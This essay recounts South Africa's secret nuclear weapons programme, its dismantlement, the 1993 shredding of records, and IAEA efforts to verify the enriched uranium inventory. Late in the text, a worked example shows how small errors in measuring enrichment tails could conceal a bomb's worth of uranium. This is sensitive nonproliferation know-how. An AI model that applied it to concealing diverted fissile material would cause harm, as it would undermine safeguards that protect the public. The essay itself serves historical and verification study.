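# South Africa's nuclear dismantlement and whether a weapons capability can be erased

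## What South Africa built, and why it stopped

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices between 1979 and 1989, dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, and disclosed them only in March 1993. It is the only country to have made its own nuclear weapons and voluntarily given them up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. Specialists use the term "rollback" for giving up a capability already acquired. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks on civilian nuclear programmes, examined the remains of South Africa's programme in unusual detail. This makes South Africa the best case for studying whether a state that has learned to make a bomb can lose that ability.

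The apartheid government, which kept power with the white minority until the elections of April 1994, built the weapons. Two state bodies did most of the work. The Atomic Energy Board, which became part of the Atomic Energy Corporation in 1982 (AEC, used here for both), made the uranium and the first device. Armscor, the state arms company, built the rest.

### Why the uranium is the hard part

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, so that a chain reaction can grow rapidly. This material can be plutonium, which reactors produce, or uranium with a high share of the isotope U-235. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% U-235, and the rest is almost entirely U-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. The two isotopes behave alike in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant separates them using their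 difference in mass, which is only about 1%. Each stage slightly increases the share of U-235 and feeds its product into the next, in a long chain called a cascade.

Uranium enriched to less than 20% U-235 is low enriched uranium (LEU), used mostly as reactor fuel. At 20% or more it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and at about 90% it is weapon-grade. Enrichment also leaves a large amount of depleted uranium, or tails, which has a lower concentration of U-235 than the uranium fed into the plant.

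Getting enough fissile material is the hardest part of building a bomb, according to *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), a report by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington. South Africa's timetable supports this. The AEC had a complete device, except for its uranium core, by the middle of 1977, but its pilot enrichment plant did not produce enough HEU for one device until the second half of 1979. Construction of the plant, called the Y-Plant, had begun in 1971 next to the Pelindaba research centre near Pretoria. The first stages ran at the end of 1974, the full cascade started in March 1977, and operators withdrew the first small quantity of HEU in January 1978. J.W. de Villiers, the AEC chairman widely believed to have led the work in the 1970s, said that only three engineers had worked on the early research for the explosive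 side, which covered ballistics and implosion theory.

All the finished devices were gun-type weapons, like the Hiroshima bomb. A gun-type weapon drives together two pieces of HEU, each too small to sustain a chain reaction on its own. The main alternative, implosion, uses explosives to compress the fissile material. It needs less material but is harder to get right. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only member of the IAEA team with clearance to examine the designs. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020), he writes that South Africa chose the gun type because it had plenty of uranium, wanted only a small stockpile and was in no great hurry. Engineers also widely agree that a gun-type weapon needs no nuclear test, which suited a government that wanted to be able to deny having the bomb.

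### From mining explosives to a deterrent

Officially, the programme began as a mining project. In 1969 the AEC set up an internal committee on peaceful nuclear explosives, which were supposed to break rock or move earth more cheaply than ordinary explosives. The United States was pursuing the same idea at the time under the name Plowshare. In March 1971 the Minister of Mines approved secret research and development. A small AEC team then moved to Somchem, an explosives and propellants factory in the Cape, where it tested a scale model containing no nuclear material in May 1974. The same year the AEC told the Prime Minister, John Vorster, that a nuclear explosive was feasible, and he approved further development and an underground test site in the Kalahari desert.

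Accounts differ on what Vorster thought he was approving. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the inspectors' report on the programme, places the change to "a limited nuclear weapons deterrent programme" in 1974. De Villiers and F.W. de Klerk, the president who later ended the programme, gave the same year. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the AEC in the 1990s and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, told a conference that the aim stayed officially peaceful until about 1977. Armscor's officials gave 1978. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999), a chronology that lists these dates, also cites a declassified American intelligence report that dates the start of a formal weapons programme to 1973.

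The date of the decision matters because Stumpf argues that American nuclear sanctions backfired. In 1976 the United States stopped delivering contracted fuel for SAFARI-1, a research reactor, and after a change in American law in 1978 it also blocked enriched uranium meant for the Koeberg nuclear power station near Cape Town. Both were subject to international inspection. Washington kept South Africa's advance payment for the SAFARI-1 fuel and demanded full payment for enrichment work on the Koeberg fuel. In Stumpf's view, the cut-offs and financial penalties together probably pushed the country towards the bomb. If Vorster had already chosen a deterrent in 1974, the sanctions could not have caused that decision, though they may well have hardened it. The IAEA team worked from programme records and interviews, and Stumpf had an institution to defend, so 1974 looks like the better date. Still,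 a secret programme rarely changes purpose in a single event, and some of the engineers may have believed for years that the work was peaceful.

By 1977 the Kalahari site, called Vastrap, had two deep test shafts. The AEC planned a "cold" test there for August, a full rehearsal with depleted uranium in place of HEU. Barletta and Ellington report that a real explosion was to follow in 1978. On 30 July 1977 a Soviet surveillance satellite found the site, and after a second satellite made further passes on 6 August, Moscow alerted Washington. Western governments put pressure on Pretoria within days. The French foreign minister warned of grave consequences, which sounded like a threat to France's contract to supply the Koeberg reactors. South Africa abandoned the site before the end of August.

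In April 1978 the South African government adopted a three-phase nuclear strategy. In the first phase it would neither admit nor deny having a nuclear capability. If an enemy threatened South African territory, it would reveal this capability privately to the United States and perhaps others, hoping that they would step in. If nobody did, it would announce the weapons or set one off underground. By Stumpf's account the strategy never got beyond the first phase. ISIS calls the weapons "the last card in a political bluff". Enger (2008), writing for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, also concludes that they were probably meant only as a deterrent. Many members of the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that came to power in 1994, did not believe this. Roger Jardine, its coordinator for science and technology policy, was among those who thought that the government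 would have used the bombs on black Africans to save itself.

In November 1979 the AEC fitted the first HEU into a device built for rapid transport to the Kalahari. It remained a demonstration device for the rest of the programme, and no aircraft could have delivered it.

Two months earlier, on 22 September 1979, an American satellite had recorded a brief double flash near the southern tip of Africa, a pattern characteristic of a nuclear explosion. Stumpf rejects any South African involvement, arguing that no device had a core until November. A panel of scientists appointed by President Carter thought the signal was probably not nuclear, but the CIA, Los Alamos and two other American agencies disagreed. *South Africa's Nuclear Autopsy*, by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the arms trade, cites a June 1980 CIA assessment that a small test had probably taken place and had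 probably involved Israel and South Africa. Stumpf's point about the core is a good argument against a purely South African bomb, but it doesn't rule out South African help with another country's bomb.

### Armscor takes over

In 1979 the government handed bomb-building to Armscor and left the AEC with uranium production and theoretical work. Kelley attributes this to the embarrassment of 1977, when scientists unused to military secrecy had failed to hide their test site from satellites. Armscor's new plant, known as the Circle, opened in May 1981 about 15 kilometres from Pelindaba, deep inside a vehicle testing ground.

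The engineers there regarded the 1979 device they had inherited from the AEC as unqualified, meaning that nobody could be sure enough that it would explode when intended and only then. They finished a deliverable prototype of their own in 1982, but the first production model that met their standards did not come until August 1987.

The IAEA team attributed the delay largely to a rigorous programme of safety and security testing. Kelley writes more bluntly that a dummy military test in about 1982 exposed a serious safety defect, and that South Africa had no usable weapon from 1982 to 1988 while engineers worked on the fix. He accuses other histories of ignoring the gap or covering it up. Stumpf, the head of the AEC, said that after 1982 further devices followed "at an orderly pace". The IAEA's chronology shows none completed between 1982 and 1987, so his account is tidier than the record supports.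 This is a reason for caution when the only account of an event comes from officials who took part in it.

In September 1985 President P.W. Botha capped the programme at seven gun-type devices and stopped the work on plutonium weapons, but he let studies of implosion continue. Cost seems to have been a large part of his reason for limiting the number of weapons. Stumpf sees the cap as a possible first sign of the eventual reversal, but the programme doesn't seem to have retreated much in the rest of the decade. Armscor built a second complex, the Advena Central Laboratories, for more advanced weapons. It finished four of the six devices between 1987 and 1989. In 1988 it inspected a Kalahari shaft under cover of a newly built shed, to make sure a test was still possible. ISIS reports that it also planned to replace all seven devices by 2000 with upgraded ones, probably including some for ballistic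 missiles.

When de Klerk's government halted production in November 1989, South Africa had six completed devices, five of them deliverable, plus the highly enriched uranium core and some other parts of a seventh.

### A small programme, and mostly a local one

The Circle employed about 100 people in the early 1980s, by ISIS's count. About 40 of them worked directly on weapons, and only 20 built the devices. The rest were guards and administrators. By 1989 the staff had grown to 300, about half of them in weapons work. Barletta and Ellington give larger figures, about 400 at the project's height and about 1,000 over its whole life, presumably because they include the AEC's people. According to the Wisconsin Project, Stumpf told an audience in Washington that fewer than "five or ten people" had an overview of the entire programme. He put the total cost at under 680 million rand over ten years,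 roughly 200 million US dollars at the 1995 exchange rate.

Whether South Africa could build nuclear weapons again depends a good deal on how much of its programme came from abroad, because a state that bought its capability can lose it when the sellers stop selling. The foundations were foreign. The United States supplied SAFARI-1 and about 100 kilograms of weapon-grade fuel for it, and South African scientists trained in Europe and America. But Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* treats the country as a classic example of a programme built from the ground up by a state's own scientists, many of whom had trained elsewhere.

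Sources disagree about how much of the enrichment plant was South African work. The Wisconsin Project states that West Germany supplied the key technology in the early 1970s. A former head of the Atomic Energy Board claimed that South Africans had made 90% of the plant themselves. ISIS judged the stories of a German connection exaggerated, because the South African separating elements differ from the German ones and people who worked on the plant described years of trial and error. But the plant did contain imported valves and instruments, and the weapons programme bought machine tools and furnaces abroad in breach of sanctions. ISIS concluded that, on the whole, South Africa depended less on imports than Iraq or Pakistan did.

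The bomb design seems to have been local too. Israel worked closely with South Africa on missiles and supplied some of the AEC's small stock of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in advanced weapons. But ISIS found that the available evidence weighed against significant Israeli help with the weapons themselves. One IAEA inspector told the Wisconsin Project that he had seen no "Israeli fingerprints", though his testimony deserves only modest weight because the inspectors had agreed beforehand not to investigate foreign suppliers. The simplicity of the equipment is stronger evidence. Inspectors were surprised to find engineers using basic machine tools for jobs that normally require far better ones, which would hardly have been necessary if the programme had received generous foreign help.

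### Why de Klerk gave the weapons up

De Klerk took office in September 1989 and almost at once ordered a study of how to dismantle the weapons. He approved dismantlement in principle in November, the Y-Plant shut on 1 February 1990, and he signed the written order on 26 February.

Stumpf's explanation starts with the war in Angola, where South African forces had faced a growing Cuban army from 1975. The Soviet Union backed the Cuban force, which eventually reached 50,000 troops. By the end of the 1980s a ceasefire was in place and the Cold War was winding down. Stumpf says the deterrent had become unnecessary and could even become a liability. This fits De Klerk's public account, summarised in NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*, that the weapons were a response to a perceived Soviet threat in the region.

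The weapons had little to do with the war, which weakens this account. Kelley points out that the programme produced nothing usable when the fighting was going worst, and that nobody treated this as an emergency. Most of the usable bombs arrived in 1988 and 1989, just as the danger was passing. The armed forces had never shown much interest in them and did not object to losing them. So the end of the war probably removed an excuse for keeping the weapons more than a need for them.

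A second explanation is that de Klerk wanted to end South Africa's international isolation. Barletta and Ellington report that he told his senior advisers at a meeting in September 1989 that this would require dismantling both apartheid and the nuclear programme. Stumpf agrees that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty became attractive once foreign governments took the political reforms seriously. Lieutenant Colonel Horton, in a case study for the US Air Force's Institute for National Security Studies, attributes the reversal to both regional security and the leadership's wish for recognition.

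Some scholars add the less flattering motive that, with white rule coming to an end, de Klerk did not want the ANC to inherit the bomb or pass it on to its friends abroad. The American, British and Israeli governments shared this worry. When he ordered the study, the ANC was still banned, Nelson Mandela was still in prison, and no handover was scheduled. But Kelley describes apartheid as apparently close to collapse by then, and a president planning to negotiate its end would almost certainly have thought about who would govern next. Officials had little reason to record such a motive, and the government later destroyed most of the records.

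De Klerk may have acted for all of these reasons, but they call for different degrees of thoroughness. A government that wants recognition has to satisfy outsiders, while one that wants to disarm its successor has to get rid of the knowledge as well as the bombs, even if no outsider checks.

### What joining the treaty required

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a device before 1967. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards. Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, keeps accounts of them, and lets IAEA inspectors check that the material stays in peaceful use. South Africa joined on 10 July 1991, signed its safeguards agreement on 16 September and handed in its first inventory on 30 October.

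The treaty did not oblige South Africa to mention bombs it had already taken apart. Stumpf stresses this point, and he is right, because the obligations apply from the day a state joins. South Africa could therefore declare hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium without explaining why it had any, and for the next year and a half it gave no explanation.

Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning that what it lists is accurately stated, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that should be listed. If a state declares 100 cylinders of uranium, inspectors can check correctness by weighing the cylinders and sampling their contents, but this will not show whether there is an undeclared 101st cylinder. To check completeness, they need an independent estimate of how much uranium should exist. They therefore draw up a material balance, which compares the uranium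 that entered a plant with the uranium that left or stayed in it. A gap in the balance may mean hidden material or just poor measurement. To judge how serious a gap is, the IAEA uses a planning figure called the significant quantity, the amount of material from which it cannot rule out the making of one nuclear explosive. For HEU, this is 25 kilograms of contained U-235.

As soon as South Africa signed, the IAEA's member states asked inspectors to check that its nuclear inventory was complete, which meant going back about twenty years. In 1992 the inspectors reported that they had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. This is weaker than finding that nothing was missing, but careful inspectors usually can't say more.

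By 1989 South Africa had HEU, nuclear devices and documents that recorded how to make them. Its facilities included the Y-Plant, the Circle, the nearly finished Advena laboratories and two test shafts in the desert. It also had the people who had done the work, perhaps a thousand over the years. Even a perfect inventory of uranium and buildings would therefore cover only part of what it had acquired. When the IAEA team assessed the former weapons programme in 1993, its objectives covered the nuclear material, weapon components, laboratories, specialised equipment, design information and test shafts. The team also planned to discuss with the South Africans how to make sure that the capability "would not be regenerated". None of its listed objectives dealt with the former staff.

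## How the weapons and documents were destroyed

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons without foreign observers. Outsiders know about the process mostly from the officials who ran it, the records those officials chose to keep, and inspectors who arrived when it was nearly over.

The first plan, which de Villiers proposed on 15 February 1990 in *Phasing Out of the RSA's Nuclear Weapons Capability* (1990), was to dismantle the devices while concealing that South Africa had ever made any. The country would admit only to producing HEU. De Klerk signed his order eleven days later, and until March 1993 the government acted much as de Villiers had suggested. This makes the evidence hard to interpret, because hiding a bomb programme involves destroying many of the same things as ending one.

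### Taking the weapons apart

De Klerk gave the job to a steering committee of senior officials from the AEC, Armscor and the defence force, chaired by Stumpf. According to Stumpf's list of its tasks, which appears on the reference website Nuclear Weapon Archive, the committee had to dismantle the six devices, melt and recast their HEU together with the core of the seventh, and return it all to the AEC. It had to clean out Armscor's buildings and convert them to other work, close the Y-Plant, and advise on when to join the NPT. The 1990 plan also included destroying all the hardware and the technical design and manufacturing information, though the government did not finish destroying that information until 1993.

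De Klerk approved the detailed programme in July 1990, and engineers started on the first device that month. Armscor sent the HEU back to the AEC between 14 March and 6 September 1991. It moved the uranium at night, according to a 1994 account by David Albright, the American physicist who founded ISIS, quoted by the Nuclear Weapon Archive. At first Armscor posted military guards along the road, but it withdrew them after they attracted the attention of local residents, one of whom demanded to know what was going on. At the Circle, workers took out walls and broke up the concrete floor of the main uranium area until its radioactivity fell to background levels. An Armscor official said they wanted the room clean enough that they could plausibly deny the programme had existed.

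The last HEU reached the AEC on the night of 5 to 6 September, ten days before the safeguards agreement came into force but nearly two months after South Africa joined the NPT. Stumpf nevertheless repeated de Klerk's assurance that the country had fully dismantled its deterrent before joining.

Sources disagree about how long the weapons' hardware outlasted the removal of their highly enriched uranium (HEU). Stumpf said that the dismantling was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. According to Albright, the main non-nuclear components, detailed drawings and photographs remained after the HEU was removed. He says engineers began destroying many of them only in 1992 and were still destroying less important parts in 1994. According to Kelley, the weapons were stored at the Circle, intact except for their HEU, until 1993 in case the government wanted to restart the programme.

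Kelley examined the remains himself in 1993, and the IAEA also described the destruction as only nearly finished that April, so Stumpf's date can be right at most for the uranium work. It is harder to establish that South Africa kept the remaining hardware as a hedge. By mid-September 1991 Armscor had decontaminated the Circle and sent its equipment for melting and casting HEU to the AEC, which a government trying to keep its options open would probably not have done. The engineers may simply have dealt with the uranium first because safeguards would soon cover it, while nothing obliged South Africa to declare steel parts. Either way, South Africa had the hardware of several bombs in storage for at least its first months as a treaty member, and for well over a year if Kelley is right.

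Under the approved procedure, engineers sorted the mechanical, electrical and pyrotechnic parts by how much each revealed about the design. They were to break the sensitive parts down into raw material or harmless pieces, cut and melt them, or, for pyrotechnics, detonate them. Officials told the IAEA that they had also destroyed the software for the computerised test equipment, which left the equipment useless.

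In practice, Kelley says, the process was "haphazard". Some parts simply went into storage. The engineers cut up others to make them unusable but kept the pieces, which he thought could still serve as models for a new programme. Stray items lay around the workshops and the measurement laboratory months after the programme had officially ended.

He says this is partly because the Circle's engineers did the work. They concentrated on mechanical things, paid little or no attention to computer codes, and spent little time on the records of the AEC, which Armscor did not control. This was a serious gap because the AEC had written computer models of the gun mechanism and the chain reaction in the 1970s, and erasing the test software at the Circle would have left those models untouched.

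### The shredding of March 1993

De Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents on 17 March 1993 and told Parliament about the weapons on 24 March. He said in *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993) that he had decided "last week" to call the session, so he chose disclosure and ordered the shredding within days of each other. He also offered inspectors full access to the programme's facilities and their records.

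The IAEA was inconsistent about when the destruction ended. In the chronology attached to its 1993 report, it dated the completion to 23 March, the day before the speech. In the main text, it wrote that officials had destroyed "most" of the classified documents by 23 March and that the destruction was "nearly completed" when its team visited in April. The main text is probably more accurate, because the team later recommended destroying photographs and drawings that still remained.

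Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the documents destroyed. South African History Online estimates 12,000, while Kelley speaks of thousands of pages, from technical drawings to government policy. By Albright's account, the destruction of drawings had begun in 1992, so the order of 17 March probably completed work already under way. Destroying all 12,000 documents in the six days after the order would have meant about 2,000 a day, leaving staff little time to record what each one was.

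The shredding immediately damaged de Klerk's credibility. Two days after the speech, *De Klerk's bomb story 'incomplete'* (Carlin, *The Independent*, 1993) reported that officials had confirmed the loss of all relevant documents, which reinforced suspicions that the president had left things out. The ANC said in a statement that it wanted the government to release the official report on the dismantling and account for every gram of weapon-grade uranium (*ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons*, Green Left).

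They had reason to be suspicious, because the outgoing government was destroying many other records. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the abuses of the apartheid years, described this in a report that the broadcaster SABC has put online. According to the commission's chronology, it emerged in 1991 that the intelligence service had destroyed a recording of a meeting between Nelson Mandela and P.W. Botha. State lawyers then argued that "sensitive" records fell outside the Archives Act. In July 1993, with Cabinet approval, the government's Security Secretariat advised all departments to destroy classified records they had received from elsewhere, except papers that authorised spending or other action. Fear of spreading bomb designs may well explain why officials shredded the weapon drawings, but it doesn't explain the destruction of these other records, and a government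 with these habits might have shredded the rest of the nuclear papers anyway.

### Who checked

De Klerk told Parliament that he had appointed W.L. Mouton, a professor of nuclear physics, as an independent auditor. Mouton was to check that the two organisations had accounted for every gram of nuclear material and destroyed all the hardware and design information. "This has been done," de Klerk said. Stumpf also said in 1995 that the auditor was to examine the entire process.

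Kelley disagrees. He writes that Mouton largely confined himself to the removal and return of the HEU, which seems to have gone well, and did not oversee the destruction of non-nuclear parts or technical documents. What the inspectors saw partly supports Kelley. A month after de Klerk's assurance, South African officials showed some of them weapon components that the engineers had kept, some only partly destroyed, so his claim about all the hardware was at least overstated. The gap in oversight matters less for the HEU, because the IAEA later audited the transfer records itself. There seems to have been no independent witness to the destruction of the documents.

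### What nobody recorded, and what survived

Staff never made some of the records that inspectors could have used. For the deliverable weapons, they made brief handwritten lists of the parts they removed, but they told the IAEA that they had made none for the demonstration device or the pre-production experimental devices. Neither the AEC nor Armscor had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal of little nuclear significance or financial value. That is believable, since nobody can make a bomb core from such uranium. But the experimental devices contained it, and a record would have given inspectors a separate check on how many of these devices the engineers had built.

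The most useful surviving papers were the "build-history" log books for the completed weapons and the experimental devices. Inspectors compared them with the handwritten lists and the identification numbers on the remaining parts, and found them consistent. Kelley adds that the Circle kept a full set of manufacturing documents for each device, from its production to its destruction, so that outsiders would have tangible evidence of what had existed. Keeping these records was sensible, but they help show that South Africa's account was correct far more than that it was complete, since they cannot rule out another device with its own log book.

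Other technical knowledge survived with less justification. South Africa had studied implosion and "boosting", which uses tritium to raise a weapon's yield. By Kelley's account, officials judged this work not to be sensitive because neither had gone into a finished weapon. That was a strange judgement, because a future programme would gain most from a head start in these areas. The engineers also rewrote a number of documents to remove the classified parts and keep the know-how for commercial use. One drawing from the implosion work ended up in a sales brochure for a milling machine, with no explanation of what it showed.

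Policy papers survived as well. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, recalls that the IAEA team had access to government edicts in Afrikaans but nobody to translate them, so a Norwegian inspector worked out the gist from the similarity to his own language. De Klerk's order of February 1990 survives as the Republic of South Africa's *Dismantling of Nuclear Weapons* (1990), a memorandum classified Top Secret. The historian Anna-Mart van Wyk obtained it and de Villiers's proposal, and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, put both online. Its archive also lists the South Africa Defence Force's *Programme for Dismantling of Weapons* (1990), which covers the procedures for removing weapons from the vaults.

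The government also could not shred records that other people held. In February 1994 the Mail & Guardian, a South African weekly, used evidence from a trial to challenge de Klerk's claim that the country had never acquired weapons technology or materials abroad. The case concerned mining concessions that Fanie Botha, a former mines minister, had allegedly promised to a man named Blaauw for services to the nuclear programme.

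Harris complained in *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy* that officials used the shredding as an excuse. They told researchers that most or all of the relevant papers were gone, but researchers kept finding traces in unlikely places. Harris wanted a thorough account of what the state had destroyed and an equally thorough audit of what was left. The article is undated, but it comes from the period when governments were still urging Saddam Hussein to disarm.

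### Secrecy against evidence

A weapon drawing is useful to anyone who has a copy, and inspecting the original won't reveal whether it has been copied, which is a good reason to destroy the drawing early. South Africa also had a change of government coming, and Albright, whom Harris quotes, warned that the country held information that "terrorists would be drawn to". Showing such papers to inspectors is also risky, because the IAEA employs inspectors from more than a hundred countries without nuclear weapons and does not vet them for security. Kelley recalls that some people from those countries tried aggressively to extract design information during the 1993 visits.

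The inspectors recommended that South Africa completely destroy any remaining parts, photographs and drawings that could reveal the design. They also advised keeping the archive records for three months, in case questions came up, and then destroying them.

Destroying weapons and documents deprives outsiders of the means to test what the state tells them. Kelley draws six lessons from the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, and his first is not to destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it thoroughly. Because South Africa had destroyed its weapons before the IAEA arrived, he writes, the inspectors had to rely on "circumstantial secondary data". In Iraq, his colleagues later asked about a building they had blown up, and the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they blew it up. Some of the disputes about South Africa's programme, such as when Vorster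 chose a deterrent and how much Israel helped, might have been settled long ago if the documents had survived.

According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, destroying the evidence brought a large gain in security, because no later government could recreate the arsenal without repeating much of the research. This is too confident, given what Kelley reports about the AEC's records and the computer codes. The destruction undoubtedly removed some knowledge, but it is easier to show that evidence was lost than that security improved.

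The two aims also conflict less than they seem to. Harris points out that people can ask when the government decided to build weapons, or whether it feared leaving them to a black government, without needing any bomb drawings. Officials could have kept the policy papers and destroyed only the technical ones.

Even technical papers can be taken away and kept instead of being destroyed on the spot. When Libya gave up its programme after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors found drawings and instructions for a nuclear explosive that had come from Pakistan. The head of the IAEA at first wanted to destroy the documents in Libya under verification, but then agreed to hand them to a state that already had nuclear weapons, which could assess them and preserve them as legal evidence. Kelley admits that nobody could tell whether they were the only copies.

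South Africa could have done something similar. It had no outsider to turn to while the programme was secret, but it did after 24 March, and Kelley was at work there within weeks. The government had kept many of its drawings for more than two years after deciding to get rid of the weapons. Keeping them under guard for a few more months would have added little risk and let a cleared inspector read them before they were destroyed. So Kelley's lesson seems right for South Africa, at least. He accepts that it is harder to follow where inspectors may have to leave in a hurry. In Iraq, his team rightly worried that it might have to leave before making the equipment harmless.

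The IAEA then lost much of the evidence its inspectors had gathered. It kept the detailed files from the 1993 visits locked up and did not share them with any member state, so there was no second set. In 2004 its staff could find almost none of them. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Kelley had to reconstruct much of his 2020 account from memory, so some caution is warranted about details that nobody else confirms.

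### The programme nobody inspected

South Africa also had a chemical and biological weapons programme, and what happened to its papers shows that a government's claim to have destroyed documents may be unreliable. Heinonen (2016), in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, notes that only the nuclear programme underwent international verification, and only after it had been dismantled. South Africa had ratified the treaty banning biological weapons in 1975, yet it developed them in the 1980s and reportedly used them. De Klerk told Parliament in March 1993 that his government's "far-reaching and drastic decisions" covered chemical and biological weapons too. But papers that the government had supposedly destroyed turned up in private hands after the 1997 arrest of Wouter Basson, the army doctor who had run the chemical and biological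 programme.

The same government gave the assurances about the nuclear papers in the same years. No comparable cache of bomb drawings seems to have surfaced, but that is only mildly reassuring, because it took a criminal case to expose the chemical and biological papers. The better reason for confidence is that somebody with hidden bomb drawings would still need tens of kilograms of HEU, which inspectors can weigh and compare with what the plant could have made. Inspectors keep no such accounts of microbes, and a biologist can regrow a culture from a tiny sample.

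## What the uranium accounts could prove

All of South Africa's HEU came from one plant, the Y-Plant, so the way to check for hidden bomb material is to compare the plant's total output with the declared stock. Inspectors could weigh and sample the stock, but it was much harder to work out what the plant had produced since the 1970s, because no inspector had ever watched it run. VERTIC (2021), a London group that specialises in verifying treaties, describes this as the only practical experience of trying to verify the output of an enrichment programme that ran outside international safeguards.

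### Fifteen years of paperwork

South Africa's first inventory covered its nuclear material as of 30 September 1991. Checking that it was correct took a lot of routine work. By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out more than 150 inspections. In August 1992 its inspectors took inventory at the country's facilities almost simultaneously, which made it hard to move material between sites so that it would be counted twice.

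To check completeness, inspectors had to examine the plant's history. A team of senior safeguards officials began meeting the AEC in December 1991, and the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) sets out what they asked for. The AEC at first offered the Y-Plant's operating records. The team considered these insufficient, so the AEC added the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption from 1980 onwards, and figures for imports and for movements of uranium between plants. It also gave the team access to the accounts of its second enrichment plant, the Z-Plant, which made LEU for the Koeberg power station.

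The team was lucky that the records existed. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of the AEC's went back to the mid-1970s. If the AEC had kept only five years of records, inspectors arriving in 1991 would have found none for about two-thirds of the months in which the Y-Plant made HEU.

The records were far too extensive to read in full, so the team checked a random selection for consistency. It also examined in detail certain periods when production had fluctuated, because an operator diverting product would have to explain a fall in recorded output. The AEC explained that it had fitted improved separating elements, withdrawn LEU for Koeberg fuel and, for a short time, fed the plant with depleted uranium.

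The several kinds of record were useful because each could be used to check the others. The Y-Plant used a lot of power to pump gas through its stages, so a secret production run should have shown up in the electricity figures even if nobody entered it in the product register. The team compared these figures with logs of which stages were running and with registers of what went in and came out. The records were internally consistent and matched the declared production. However, the electricity data began only in 1980, so they could not be used to check the plant's first HEU run, from January 1978 to August 1979.

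A bigger worry was that all these documents came from the AEC. In PNNL's *South Africa*, part of a video series by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, former inspectors recall how they tested for forgery. South Africa would not let the records leave the country but allowed the team to take some samples, which the FBI and agencies from other countries dated from the ink and other signs. They all got the same result. An inspector named only as Rich says he had never doubted the papers, because he came to recognise the quirks of the people who filled them in and didn't think anybody could fake that.

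Dating the ink shows when someone wrote an entry, but not whether the entry is accurate. But in the early 1980s the AEC had no inspectors at the Y-Plant to deceive, and it needed accurate logs to run an unreliable plant. Those logs are therefore better evidence than anything it could have written for the IAEA in 1991.

### The balance that wouldn't close

The team used the records to draw up a material balance for each enrichment plant. The balance tracked U-235 in particular, which enrichment redistributes but does not create or destroy.

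In 1992 the IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the uranium balances of both plants. It did not publish the size of either discrepancy, and thought the AEC's accounting might be the cause. The AEC had measured its enriched uranium to the standards of the day, but it had no formal programme for controlling measurements of depleted uranium because management thought the material had little financial value.

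It isn't obvious why sloppy measurement of near-worthless leftovers should matter much. An illustrative example helps here, with invented quantities but concentrations close to the Y-Plant's. Suppose a plant makes one tonne of HEU, enriched to 90%, from natural uranium containing 0.711% U-235, and leaves tails containing 0.46%. Both the total uranium and the U-235 have to balance, which fixes the quantity of tails:

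tails = 1 tonne × (0.90 − 0.00711) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.0046) ≈ 356 tonnes

| | Uranium (tonnes) | Share of U-235 | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium fed in | 357 | 0.711% | 2,536 |
| HEU product | 1 | 90% | 900 |
| Tails | 356 | 0.46% | 1,636 |

The tails are very dilute, but there is so much of the material that it contains nearly twice as much U-235 as the HEU does. If the tails' true average is 0.45% U-235 and the operator has recorded 0.46%, that error of 0.01 percentage points across 356 tonnes comes to about 36 kilograms of U-235, which is more than the significant quantity for HEU of 25 kilograms. Somebody could remove that much as extra HEU and the books would still balance.

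The AEC's real uncertainty was about seven times larger than the error in this example. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, brought together the figures that the AEC had made public. Thomas Cochran worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The AEC put the average U-235 content of the tails at 0.456%, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points, and Cochran learned from other sources that there were about 371 tonnes of them. The AEC calculated that it could know the amount of U-235 in its HEU only to within 526 kilograms either way, at two standard deviations, a range that should include the true value about 95% of the time. That is 21 significant quantities. (Cochran's abstract has 256 kilograms, evidently a slip, since 371 tonnes multiplied by twice 0.071% comes to about 526.)

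Shrinking that margin to a single significant quantity would require knowing the average to within about 0.003 percentage points, about twenty times more precisely than the AEC did. The way the AEC had stored the tails made this hard. They were in about 600 cylinders by Cochran's count and more than 270 by Stumpf's. Operators had typically filled each cylinder in five or six layers, and the U-235 content had varied between 0.2% and 0.6% over the years. Nobody had mixed the contents, so a sample from one layer reveals little about the next.

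The AEC had calculated its own yearly figures for "material unaccounted for", the difference between the amount of uranium in the records and the amount measured. The team accepted these figures but left them out of its evaluation. The AEC had produced them mainly for financial audits. It lacked suitable instruments for measuring uranium left inside the equipment, and the plant's managers had been unwilling to stop production to drain the equipment.

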